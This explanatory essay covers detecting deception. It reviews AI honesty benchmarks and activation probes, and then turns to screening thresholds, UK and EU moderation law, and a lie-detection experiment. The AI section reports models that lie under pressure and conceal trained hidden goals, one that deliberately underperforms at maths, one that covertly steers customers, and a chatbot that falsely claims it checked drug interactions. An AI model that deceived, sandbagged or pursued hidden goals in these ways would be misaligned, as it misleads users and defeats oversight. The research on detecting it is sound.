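People sometimes rely on visible flaws to detect fake voices and video. The FBI describes fake job applicants whose lips do not match their words in online interviews, or who can be heard coughing while the face on the screen does not move. But it warns that synthetic content is becoming harder to detect, so the absence of such flaws is weak evidence that a video is real.

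Testing a file's origin is useful when the speaker wants someone to rely on that origin. If a caller says he is a woman's grandson, evidence that his voice is synthetic contradicts his claim, and she can hang up and call her grandson on his usual number. If the recruiter in Case A sends a generated photograph of the office where the job is supposed to be, it matters a great deal that no one photographed such an office, but it doesn't matter if he only used a computer to draw the border around his advertisement.

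## Detecting deception by AI systems

An evaluator can test an AI system for deception in ways that would be impossible with a person. She can ask a model the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. She can rerun a conversation with one sentence changed and see whether the answer changes. If she has a copy of the model, she can also record the numbers it computes while it writes.

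These methods require access to the model. A company can use them on its own chatbot, and anyone with enough computing power can use them on an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters. A messaging service that sees only what a stranger's chatbot writes cannot use them, and has to rely on the same evidence it would use for a human sender.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

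A false statement by a model may be a lie or a mistake. To tell these apart, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare a model's answers when it has a reason to mislead with its answers when it has none. They treat the neutral answer as the model's belief if the model also answers related questions consistently. They adopt the traditional definition of lying, but instead of testing separately for the intention it requires, they write situations in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone.

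The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition whose truth the researchers know, such as whether a zoo has living woolly mammoths. The procedure, as Scale Labs' *MASK* describes it, has five steps:

1. Put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, for example by making it the spokesman for someone with something to hide, and record its statement.
2. In separate conversations, ask it about the proposition directly, three times. If the answers differ, record that it has no stable belief.
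3. Ask two related questions. If the answers do not fit the direct one, again record no belief.
4. Have another language model work out which version of the proposition each response commits to. A remark such as "some people say" commits to nothing.
5. Compare the statement with the belief. If they differ, the model lied, and if they match, it was honest. If it avoided the question or has no belief, count the response as evasive.

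When the situation itself supplies the relevant facts, the procedure skips the belief questions and assumes that the model believes what it has read.

The verdict on honesty does not depend on whether the proposition is true. A chatbot that consistently recommended bleach as a cancer cure, with or without pressure, would count as honest but inaccurate, much like the seller in Case B. The benchmark also does not cover lies of omission, so a model that misleads people by withholding information can get a perfect score.

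Ren and colleagues checked their automated verdicts against hand labels on 150 examples, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, after it answered under pressure, to step out of its role and report whether it had told the truth. Its reports matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. These checks suggest that the automated judge classifies responses well, but they are weaker evidence about what a model believes, because the neutral answers and the later reports come from the same model.

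In the original tests, no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. Ten leading models of the time lied in 27% to 63% of cases, and larger models knew more but did not lie less. Newer models do much better, and the highest honesty scores that Scale Labs lists are about 96%.

However, the honesty score is the share of responses that are not lies, so evasive responses count the same as honest ones. Roughly 25–35% of responses are evasive, depending on the model. If a model is honest 60% of the time, evasive 30% and dishonest 10%, it scores 90%, although it lies in one in seven cases where it has a belief and gives a clear answer.

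### Measuring what the listener comes to believe

A test of what the model believes can miss a true statement that misleads. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, look at the listener instead. They measure *belief misalignment*, which is how much further from the truth a conversation leaves her:

M = (‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁) / n

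Here φ is a list of statements, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The speaker sends n messages, and the listener's beliefs about the statements are b₀ before the first message and bₙ after the last. The double bars denote the sum of the sizes of the errors across all the statements. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

Case D, the chatbot that falsely claims to have checked two drugs for interactions, shows how the formula works. Suppose the drugs are safe together. The user starts with a belief of 0.5 that they are safe and 0.5 that the chatbot has checked, and the chatbot raises both to 0.95. Her error about the drugs falls from 0.5 to 0.05, while her error about the check rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Her total error is 1 both before and after, so M is zero because her gain in accuracy about the drugs offsets her loss in accuracy about the check.

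Combining belief changes across facts is a serious weakness in a detector of danger to life, because a chatbot could teach a patient ten true things about a medicine and one fatal falsehood and still appear to have improved her beliefs. The evaluator should instead calculate the change separately for each material fact. Dividing by the number of messages can also hide harm, since the same false belief scores only a fifth as much after 20 messages as after 4.

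To test the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four situations: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over a set of items. Another model estimated the listener's beliefs as the conversation went on. Twenty people then rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the correlation between their ratings and each of five automated measures. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no linear relationship.

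| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of the changes in the listener's beliefs, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages that a model judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages that a model judged false | 0.609 |
| A model's average rating of how deceptive the messages were | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment's small lead over the next-best measure could easily be chance, since there were only 60 dialogues. Its lead over counting false messages is more convincing, and makes sense because a listener can draw a false conclusion from true remarks. But the listener in these experiments was a model with no reason to be suspicious, so no person was misled, and a real house buyer might have doubted the seller.

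Abdulhai and colleagues report that models deceived in about 26% of their messages without being instructed to. In the tasks they tested, the speaker was trying to persuade or bargain, so the figure doesn't measure how often a chatbot deceives people who ask it ordinary questions.

The method requires a list of the true facts but no information about the speaker's mind. An evaluator could therefore apply it to the human seller in Case B. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

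### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, or activations, in a series of layers. A probe is a classifier that looks for a pattern in these numbers. In the simplest kind, each activation in a list *h* has a weight in a matching list *w*, and the probe adds up the weighted activations and a constant *c*, then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

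p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

To build such a probe for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the speaker believes to be false, researchers typically:

1. collect examples of a model telling the truth and of it saying things it believes are false;
2. record the activations for each example;
3. adjust the weights until the probe separates the two groups;
4. run the probe on ordinary conversations and set a threshold that flags only a few of them, such as 1%;
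5. test it on kinds of falsehood that were not in the training examples.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, later found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold. When the researchers corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

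In one study, asking a model about its own statements worked well as a way to detect lies. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on five groups of lies by Anthropic's Claude models. It reports AUROC, which measures how reliably a detector ranks lies above honest statements (0.5 is chance). Asking the model to classify its own statements scored 0.82 on average. The best method, which put the question to a version of the model trained to be more honest, scored 0.88. Probes did worse than simple prompting.

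Cooney and colleagues then tested whether detectors that work on lies told under instruction also work on lies that a model learned in training. For the instructed lies, they told 31 open-weight models to answer trivia questions falsely, using only questions each model otherwise answered correctly. For the trained lies, they made 13 models that each had a hidden behaviour, such as inventing academic citations, and denied it when asked. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5.

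| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's yes-or-no reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on the statement still tended to score the trained lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated the two. An evaluator who reads only an AUROC could easily overestimate how well a detector will work at deciding which messages to flag.

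A language model that read the suspects' written reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which favours a judge that reads reasoning.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to report their own lies. The models' AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. Training transferred best between similar-looking situations. For example, training on false denials of one ability helped the models detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This suggests that the models had learned to recognise particular situations rather than lying in general.

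### The 2026 probes

More varied training data seems to help considerably. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. The falsehoods in the transcripts contradict either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers did not have to establish what each model privately believed. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, although they relied on another language model to check the labels.

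Some of their probes are simple classifiers like the one above, and others are small neural networks that combine activations from many tokens and layers. In most tests, the researchers add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the statement. They record the probe's score with the answer "Yes" filled in, then with "No", and use the difference to cancel out anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally.

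They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone:

- Models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, sometimes falsely. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.
- Models gave an answer to a multiple-choice question ten times out of ten, then met a hint that pointed to a different one. The most complex probe was almost perfect at telling whether the final answer matched the original belief, except on some of the smaller models.
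- Eight models denied having a hidden goal that they did have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of them, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a belief about the user's gender. It was only 0.63 for a model that deliberately did badly at maths.

In the clearest demonstration, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud-computing company and to deny doing so. The probe detected 94% of these denials and flagged 2% of the model's honest denials. A model without that goal could truthfully make the same denial word for word, so a judge that read only the text could not have told the two apart.

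Seven of the eight models with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues, so the newer probes clearly improve on the earlier ones. However, the figures probably overstate how well the newer probes work. In the political test, the researchers dropped every answer that was neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive. For the models with hidden goals, they kept only lies that a judge could recognise from the model's reasoning, and honest denials that the same judge cleared. They also set each 2% threshold using honest answers from the model under test, which an evaluator of an unfamiliar chatbot might not have.

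The probes also did not clearly outperform asking the model. Across the eight models, comparing the probabilities of replies admitting and denying a falsehood produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Because this comparison uses the probabilities of both replies, it can detect a lie even when the model would reply with a denial.

### How researchers decide that a model lied

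Every figure for these detectors depends on correctly labelled examples of lies and honest statements. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often cannot label examples correctly. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system says something *because* of what it will make someone believe, and raise three objections to existing examples.

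Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may have learned only a reflex triggered by the name, rather than a strategy for changing what Alice believes. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. One way to test whether it is trying to deceive its owner is to see whether it behaves differently when the owner is obviously sceptical.

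**Role-play is not clearly deception.** In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said they were safe, but wrote its answer like a scene in a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. MASK counts this as a lie, although the model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted that guess, so this doesn't prove that the model suspected a researcher while playing the part.

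**A prompt may change what a model believes.** Smith and his co-authors told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen when questioned, and they found it very difficult to make it drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, the model was not lying when it called itself Qwen, even though it would say "Gemini" in any other conversation.

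Other researchers have run into the same problems. When Hopkins and colleagues had a language model recheck their labels using complete information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to conceal something, and found limited evidence that most of the families held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One of these models should have believed its user was female, but assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

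For a detector that protects the public, the objection about reflexes matters least, because a wrong answer about a safe dose is equally dangerous whether or not it is a reflex. Role-play matters more. The detector should not flag fiction, but a chatbot that plays a confident pharmacist for a real patient is not writing fiction. The most troublesome objection is that a prompt may change the model's beliefs, which would undermine the comparison between neutral and pressured answers that MASK relies on.

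### Detecting falsehood instead of intent

One approach is to look only for statements a model knows are false, rather than for intent to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce in experiments, and researchers do not have to show that the model had a plan. Smith and his co-authors think this approach is promising but point out that it still requires knowing what the model believes. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger may know they are wrong, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right.

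Hollinsworth and colleagues adopt this approach and accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a software tool.
- The model says it with high probability when the researcher removes a pressure to deny it and changes as little else as possible.
- The model performed well in training that it could not have mastered without learning it.

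Evidence from the conversation is the easiest to check because anyone can read it, but a model may overlook something in a long transcript. Removing the pressure works only if doing so doesn't also change the model's belief. Evidence from training is the weakest of the three because it shows what a model has learned but not whether it uses that knowledge when asked.

Some models reveal a belief in how they perform a task, which is more convincing evidence than a direct answer. Cooney and colleagues trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one model used the feminine form of the verb, although the request did not mention gender. In tests of this kind, the better versions of these models acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time.

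In other cases, the evidence is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues studied a model trained to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password. When they had it write the user's next message, it reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, which suggests that it could detect its errors. But it also reported one after 40% of its correct solutions. If half the solutions were wrong, only about two-thirds of those it flagged would be wrong.

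The model that deliberately did badly at maths in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study is a good test of the reply. Judged by its training, it should know about its hidden goal, but the probe hardly distinguished its false denials from honest answers (AUROC 0.63). The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Cooney and colleagues had found that related models reasoned about underperforming when answering 94% of new maths questions. Both results make sense if these models know what they are doing while they do the maths but do not reliably recall it when someone asks about their goals.

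The model that promoted the cloud company raises a similar difficulty. It was trained to do this when serving business customers but to behave normally for free users. When free users asked whether it had the hidden goal, it said no, and the probe caught only 2% of these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may "believe" that it has no such goal. This is plausible, but if researchers explain a missed lie by saying that the model did not believe it was lying, they risk making the claim that their detector works impossible to refute. Such an explanation needs separate evidence, which Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for in the maths case with another tool for interpreting activations.

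Using a probe to target statements the model knows are false deals with the problem of reflexes, but much of the difficulty with role-play and changed beliefs remains. This target also excludes honest errors and misleading selections of true facts, so a low score does not mean that the model's advice is safe.

### A chatbot with no settled belief

In Case D, the evaluator can ask the chatbot in a new conversation whether the two drugs interact. She cannot find out in the same way whether it believes it ran a check, because nothing has happened yet in a new conversation. She has to adapt the MASK procedure:

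1. Copy the original conversation up to the point just before the false claim.
2. Remove anything that put pressure on the chatbot, such as the user begging for reassurance.
3. Ask the chatbot which tools it has used so far, and repeat this in three separate copies.
4. In further copies, ask related questions, such as which database it consulted and what the database returned.

If the chatbot consistently reports that it has used no tools, it can give an accurate account of its own actions, and its claim to the user counts as a lie in MASK's sense. But its answers may alternate between yes and no. It may not be able to see a record of its own tool use, or it may use the word "check" for recalling something from its training. Hopkins and colleagues found models that chose an answer because a star marked it, then gave an unrelated reason. They suggest that the part of the process that writes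 the explanation may have no access to the real cause. A chatbot asked about its own checking could have the same limitation.

| Method | The chatbot consistently reports no check | Its neutral answers vary |
|---|---|---|
| MASK procedure | A lie | Evasive, and so not a lie |
| Belief misalignment, for the fact of the check | The user is misled | The user is misled |
| Probe | Likely to flag the claim, if it works on this kind of lie | No dependable result |
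| Comparison with the tool log | The claim is false | The claim is false |

MASK can therefore give a chatbot a higher honesty score for being confused. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims in 100 conversations that it ran a check, and in 40 of them it has a settled belief that it did not. MASK would count 40 lies and 60 evasions, for an honesty score of 60%. If an update reduced those 40 conversations to 10, the score would rise to 90%, although all 100 users would still believe the check took place.

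A probe cannot solve this problem, because it can only detect a conflict with a belief the chatbot has. A low score also would not show that the chatbot ran the check. The evaluator can find that out from the tool log without knowing what the chatbot believes, so they should look there first. The belief tests can then help explain why the chatbot made the false claim. A chatbot that knows it has run no check needs different training, while one that cannot tell may only need to see its own log before it answers.

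## Setting the threshold and choosing the response

Every detector described so far makes mistakes, so its operator has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system warns anyone, holds up a payment or removes a message. That decision depends on the detector's error rates, how rare harmful deception is, and how much damage each kind of mistake does.

### Why most flags can be wrong

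Suppose a service carries 1,000,000 messages, and 0.1% of them (the base rate) are harmfully deceptive. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only about 8% (900 of 10,890). It still classifies 99% of all messages correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector of something rare.

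If b is the base rate, s is the share of harmful messages that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate (the share of innocent messages that it flags), then:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Catching more of the harmful messages would barely raise precision, which would reach only 9% even if s were 100%. Cutting f from 1% to 0.01%, however, leaves about 100 wrong flags instead of 9,990 and raises precision to 90%. An f of 0.01% is a demanding target, since researchers set the probes described in the last section to flag 1% or 2% of honest statements.

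The operator can also change the base rate by choosing which messages the detector checks. Suppose it checks only messages that recipients have reported, and a fifth of those are harmful. With the same error rates, its precision would be 96%. In practice it would probably be lower, because innocent messages that people report tend to look suspicious. A successful detector can also lower the base rate. If it drives away most fraudsters and the rate falls to 0.01%, fewer than one flag in a hundred will be right, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

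### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation, made when the US Department of Energy was using polygraph tests to screen its employees for spies. The calculation assumes 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (the same measure as the AUROC used for probes) of 0.90. The last column below is simple division.

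| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. The messaging example avoided this trade-off by assuming a better detector that flagged fewer innocent messages and still caught 90% of the harmful ones. An operator who only raises the threshold of an existing detector will catch fewer harmful messages.

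The assumed accuracy was generous. The median accuracy index in the laboratory studies that the National Research Council examined was 0.86, and the council expected real screening to be less accurate. It concluded that if agencies screened employees by polygraph, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation and never directly to action against the employee. The Department of Energy later reduced its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces false accusations, but it improves precision only if spies are more common among those still tested.

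Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually follow them with a more accurate one. The polygraph has no such follow-up, but messages flagged by an automated detector can often be checked by telephoning the employer or reading the tool log. Suppose a second check also catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and its errors are independent of the first. Applied to the 10,890 flagged messages, it would leave 810 harmful ones and about 100 innocent ones, a precision of 89%. The National Research Council thought that combining tests in this way was promising in theory but found no serious research on it. Independence is the weakest assumption in this calculation, because a second language model that reads the same message may well repeat the first one's mistake, while a call to the employer brings in new evidence.

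### A rule for acting

Let p be the probability that a message is harmful deception. Let C be the cost of intervening wrongly and L the loss that a correct intervention would prevent. On average, intervening prevents pL of loss and causes (1 − p)C of harm. It is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

If missing a case and intervening wrongly are equally bad, the system should act when p exceeds 50%. If missing a case is nine times as bad, it should act when p exceeds 10%.

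L is the loss the response would prevent, which is usually less than the whole harm. If one person in five heeds a warning, the warning prevents a fifth of the harm. The table below uses invented figures for a message that would cost its recipient $2,000 if it were fraudulent.

| Response | What a wrongful intervention does | C | L | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Annoys the user and makes later warnings easier to ignore | $4 | $400 | 1% |
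| Human review | Exposes an innocent message to a stranger and wastes the stranger's time | $25 | $1,000 | 2.4% |
| Payment delay | Makes rent late or loses a purchase | $100 | $1,400 | 6.7% |
| Removal and account closure | Silences an honest person and may end a business | $5,000 | $1,800 | 74% |

Human review prevents less than a payment delay here because the victim may pay before anyone reads the message.

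These thresholds compare each response with doing nothing. When there are several possible responses, the system should choose the one with the largest value of pL − (1 − p)C. With these figures, it would warn when p is between 1% and 3.4%, send the message for review up to 16%, delay the payment up to 92%, and remove the message only above 92%. The flags in the messaging example are right about 8% of the time, which would justify human review on average. The better detector's flags are right 90% of the time, which would justify delaying a payment but not closing an account. An operator can also combine responses, such as by holding a payment while a reviewer reads the message.

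The rule depends on accurate probabilities and costs. A classifier score of 0.8 means an 80% probability only if about 80% of the messages with that score turn out to be harmful, which the operator has to check. Small costs are also easy to leave out. If the operator put the cost of an unnecessary warning at ten cents, the threshold for warning would fall to 0.025%. This is below the base rate, so the system would attach a warning to almost every message and users would stop reading the warnings.

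When a life is at stake, L can be large enough to justify almost any removal. On the forum for cancer patients described earlier, a false claim about bleach would cause one expected grave injury. If the operator counts that injury as a loss of $1 million and removal would prevent 80% of it, L is $800,000. With C still at $5,000, the threshold for removal falls to 0.6%. A system that used this threshold would delete a lot of sound medical advice. Deleting sound advice can also injure people, so C has to include those injuries. If wrongly removing a genuine drug warning would do $200,000 of harm, the threshold goes back up to 20%.

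The result also depends on whose losses count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Backs Ofcom Crackdown on Social Media Fraud* (2026) reports that fraud losses in the United Kingdom reached nearly £660 million in the first half of 2026. In the same article, Jonathan Frost of BioCatch complains that large advertising services keep the revenue from scam adverts while banks reimburse many of the victims. BioCatch sells fraud detection, so he has a commercial interest, but his point follows from the rule. A platform that bears none of the loss will treat L as close to zero and remove too little, while a bank that must reimburse victims, but does not bear the trouble that a delay causes honest customers, will delay too much.

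Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has proposed rules that would change this calculation for platforms. Its draft code on fraudulent advertising contains nearly 40 measures, and a company that fell short could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater (Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026)). One measure would require platforms to check that people who open an advertising account work for the business they name. The check would apply to every new advertiser, so nobody would have to estimate how likely each one is to be dishonest.

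### Reasonable grounds to infer

In the United Kingdom, section 192 of the Online Safety Act already sets a legal threshold for removing posts. A service must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that someone's conduct and state of mind meet the definition of a relevant offence, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence applies. This test is awkward to apply because, as the OSA Network's *Annex D illegal content judgements guidance* notes, content by itself is not an offence. Someone has to have done something with it, usually with a particular intention or belief.

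Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) explains that the standard for judging content illegal is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that a finding against a post has no criminal consequences for the person who wrote it. For fraud, Ofcom asks whether it is more reasonable overall to infer a dishonest false representation than to assume the opposite. As a probability, this is a threshold of about 50%, which is appropriate only if wrongly removing a post is about as bad as leaving a fraudulent one up. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, which implies a threshold of about 91%, though that threshold is better suited to prison sentences than to deleting posts.

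Ofcom accepts that a moderator often cannot know what a poster believed. It therefore allows services to infer dishonesty from what people write and how they behave online, but they must find evidence of four things:

1. a representation, such as a claim to work for a well-known firm;
2. something that suggests the representation is false, such as several accounts that share one phone number without an apparent reason;
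3. something that could lead to a gain or loss, such as an upfront fee for a job;
4. something that suggests dishonesty, such as contact details that differ from the firm's official ones.

Ofcom warns that one factor alone is unlikely to be enough, though two or three may establish all four requirements. But its lists of factors overlap. Phrases such as "fast cash" count as evidence both that a claim is false and that it could cause a loss, and anything that suggests a claim is false also counts as a sign of dishonesty. An automated system that checked each list separately could therefore treat one phrase as meeting three of the four requirements. A rubric based on the guidance should count each piece of evidence once and require at least two independent pieces.

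The standard deals with several difficulties about state of mind:

- An honest mistake or a joke is not dishonest.
- When someone reposts a message, the service considers that person's state of mind and not the original author's. A worried aunt who forwards a fraudulent investment offer in good faith has not committed fraud.
- A bot has no state of mind in law, so the service considers the person who controls it or may be assumed to control it.
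- The service does not need to know who posted the content. If a hacker used the account, the hacker's state of mind is what matters.

This standard fits Case A well. A recruiter who uses a real company's name, gives a telephone number that isn't the company's and asks for a fee has supplied most of the necessary evidence. Case B does not meet the standard, because the bleach seller's sincerity rules out both fraud and the section 179 offence. The Act also excludes offences about the safety of goods from the general category of illegal content. But a platform may prohibit more than the law does, so it can remove his advertisement under a rule against dangerous health products without deciding what he believes. In Case D, the chatbot's operator has not been dishonest if it did not know that the chatbot was inventing checks.

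Complaints help services make these judgments, especially when many different users report the same account. But complaints can also be malicious, and Ofcom mentions competitors and people who want to silence a popular account as possible sources. A service should therefore not treat the number of reports as proof.

### Notice and appeal

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets both the speaker and the person who complained challenge a decision. Article 16 requires services that host users' content to let anyone report material that may be illegal. If a service then removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, Article 17 generally requires it to give the user its reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automation.

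Article 20 gives users of online platforms, and people whose notices a platform rejected, at least six months to complain about a decision free of charge. The platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. Users can also go to a certified outside body under Article 21, although its decisions are not binding. Both articles generally exempt small companies.

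Article 17 makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", so a service does not have to tell spammers why it acted against them. This is sensible because spammers would use the explanation to write messages that are harder to detect. But the service decides who counts as a spammer. A small business that sent the same honest offer to 5,000 people might lose its account without learning why, which would make the decision harder to appeal.

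Appeals can also reveal a detector's mistakes, but counting successful appeals greatly understates the number of errors. If senders appealed only 5% of the 9,990 wrongly flagged messages and won every time, the operator would know of about 500 mistakes. Dividing 500 by the number of innocent messages would give a false positive rate of 0.05%, when the real rate was 1%. To measure the real rate, the operator has to check a random sample of flagged messages, whether or not anyone has appealed.

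### Private messages

Many frauds happen mostly in private conversations, where these appeal rights are weaker. The Digital Services Act's complaint rules apply to platforms that spread content to the public, and its preamble generally excludes private messaging from that category. An operator that blocks private messages should therefore offer its own appeal process.

British regulators have so far concentrated on other harms. Ofcom's *Statement* (November 2026) recommended automated detection of child sexual abuse images and terrorism content. In June 2025, Ofcom had proposed automated tools for detecting fraud, and it plans to consult in spring 2027 on detecting a broader range of harms. Ofcom can also issue a notice that requires a service to deal with terrorism or child abuse content, but not fraud, and the law provides for minimum standards of accuracy for the technology (Ofcom's *Annual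 Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2026)).

A wrongful intervention also harms privacy, mainly when another person reads the message. A detector that runs on the recipient's phone can warn her without showing the conversation to anyone else. If she wants help, she can agree to let a reviewer see it. Ofcom expects services to take other messages into account if the person complaining supplies them or consents to the service viewing them, and to use no more personal data than they need. The recipient could have shown the message to a friend or the police anyway, though the sender may still object that he wrote in confidence.

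Waiting for the victim's consent works badly when the victim trusts the deceiver, as most victims of investment fraud do. For large payments, a short delay that does not require anyone to read the conversation may be a better compromise.

### Unequal errors

A low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose a tenth of innocent messages come from people writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is 1%, but innocent messages from second-language writers are eleven times as likely to be flagged as other innocent messages, and they make up 55% of the wrongly flagged messages.

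Polygraph tests may be biased against stigmatised groups. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of these groups may react as deceptive people are expected to. Account data can produce a similar bias. Ofcom lists a stated location that does not match the device's language or time zone as a sign that someone may be masking their identity. A recent immigrant may show the same mismatch without masking anything, and Ofcom adds that there are many legitimate reasons for masking.

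A detector with the same error rates in two groups can still have different precision, the share of its flags that are right, if harmful messages are more common in one group. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones in both groups. If 0.1% of messages are harmful in one group and 1% in the other, its flags will be right 8% of the time in the first and 48% in the second. When the share of harmful messages differs between groups, no threshold can equalise both the error rates and the precision of an imperfect detector. For severe responses, the operator should give priority to equalising the false positive rate, because it measures an honest person's risk of being wrongly flagged. The detector may also miss fraud against some groups more often than others. One trained mostly on English may protect speakers of other languages badly even if it never accuses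 them of anything.

### How a prediction changes accusations

A detector also affects the people who read its output. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with short written statements about weekend plans. Each of 768 people wrote one true statement and one false one, and received a £2 bonus if a reader believed the lie. The researchers then trained a language model to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. It was right 67% of the time, and flagged 81% of the lies and 47% of the true statements as lies.

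Next, 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half of the statements were lies, that they would earn £0.50 for a correct answer, and that an accusation could cost the author money. The researchers divided them into four groups of 510. One group had no access to the algorithm's prediction, and another saw it automatically. People in the other two groups could request the prediction for £0.05, but in one of these groups nobody who requested it received it.

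Without the algorithm, people accused 19% of the writers of lying, although half of the statements were lies. When everyone saw the algorithm's prediction, the accusation rate rose to 30%. When people could buy the prediction, just under a third did, and the overall rate was 32%. Buyers who received the prediction "lie" made an accusation 85% of the time, compared with 40% for people who saw the same prediction without asking for it.

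The prediction itself seems to have caused most of the increase in accusations, rather than greater suspicion among the people who wanted one. In the blocked group, people who asked for a prediction and received none made accusations 28% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not ask, a difference that was not statistically significant. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may have felt less responsible for an accusation that the algorithm had recommended.

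The reported percentages imply the following numbers of accusations:

| Group of 510 | Accusations | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 98 | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw the prediction | 155 | 94 | 61 |
| Prediction available for £0.05 | 162 | 83 | 79 |

Showing everyone the prediction more than doubled the number of correct accusations and added only three wrong ones. Selling it to those who wanted it also doubled the correct accusations but added 21 wrong ones, and the group's judgments were no more accurate than chance.

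The effect could be much worse where lies are rare. If only 5% of the statements had been lies, about 8% of the algorithm's "lie" predictions would have been right. People might trust it less if they knew this, but users of a commercial detector may never learn the base rate. The experiment also involved strangers, small sums and a single judgment, so it cannot show how families or employers would behave after using such a tool for years.

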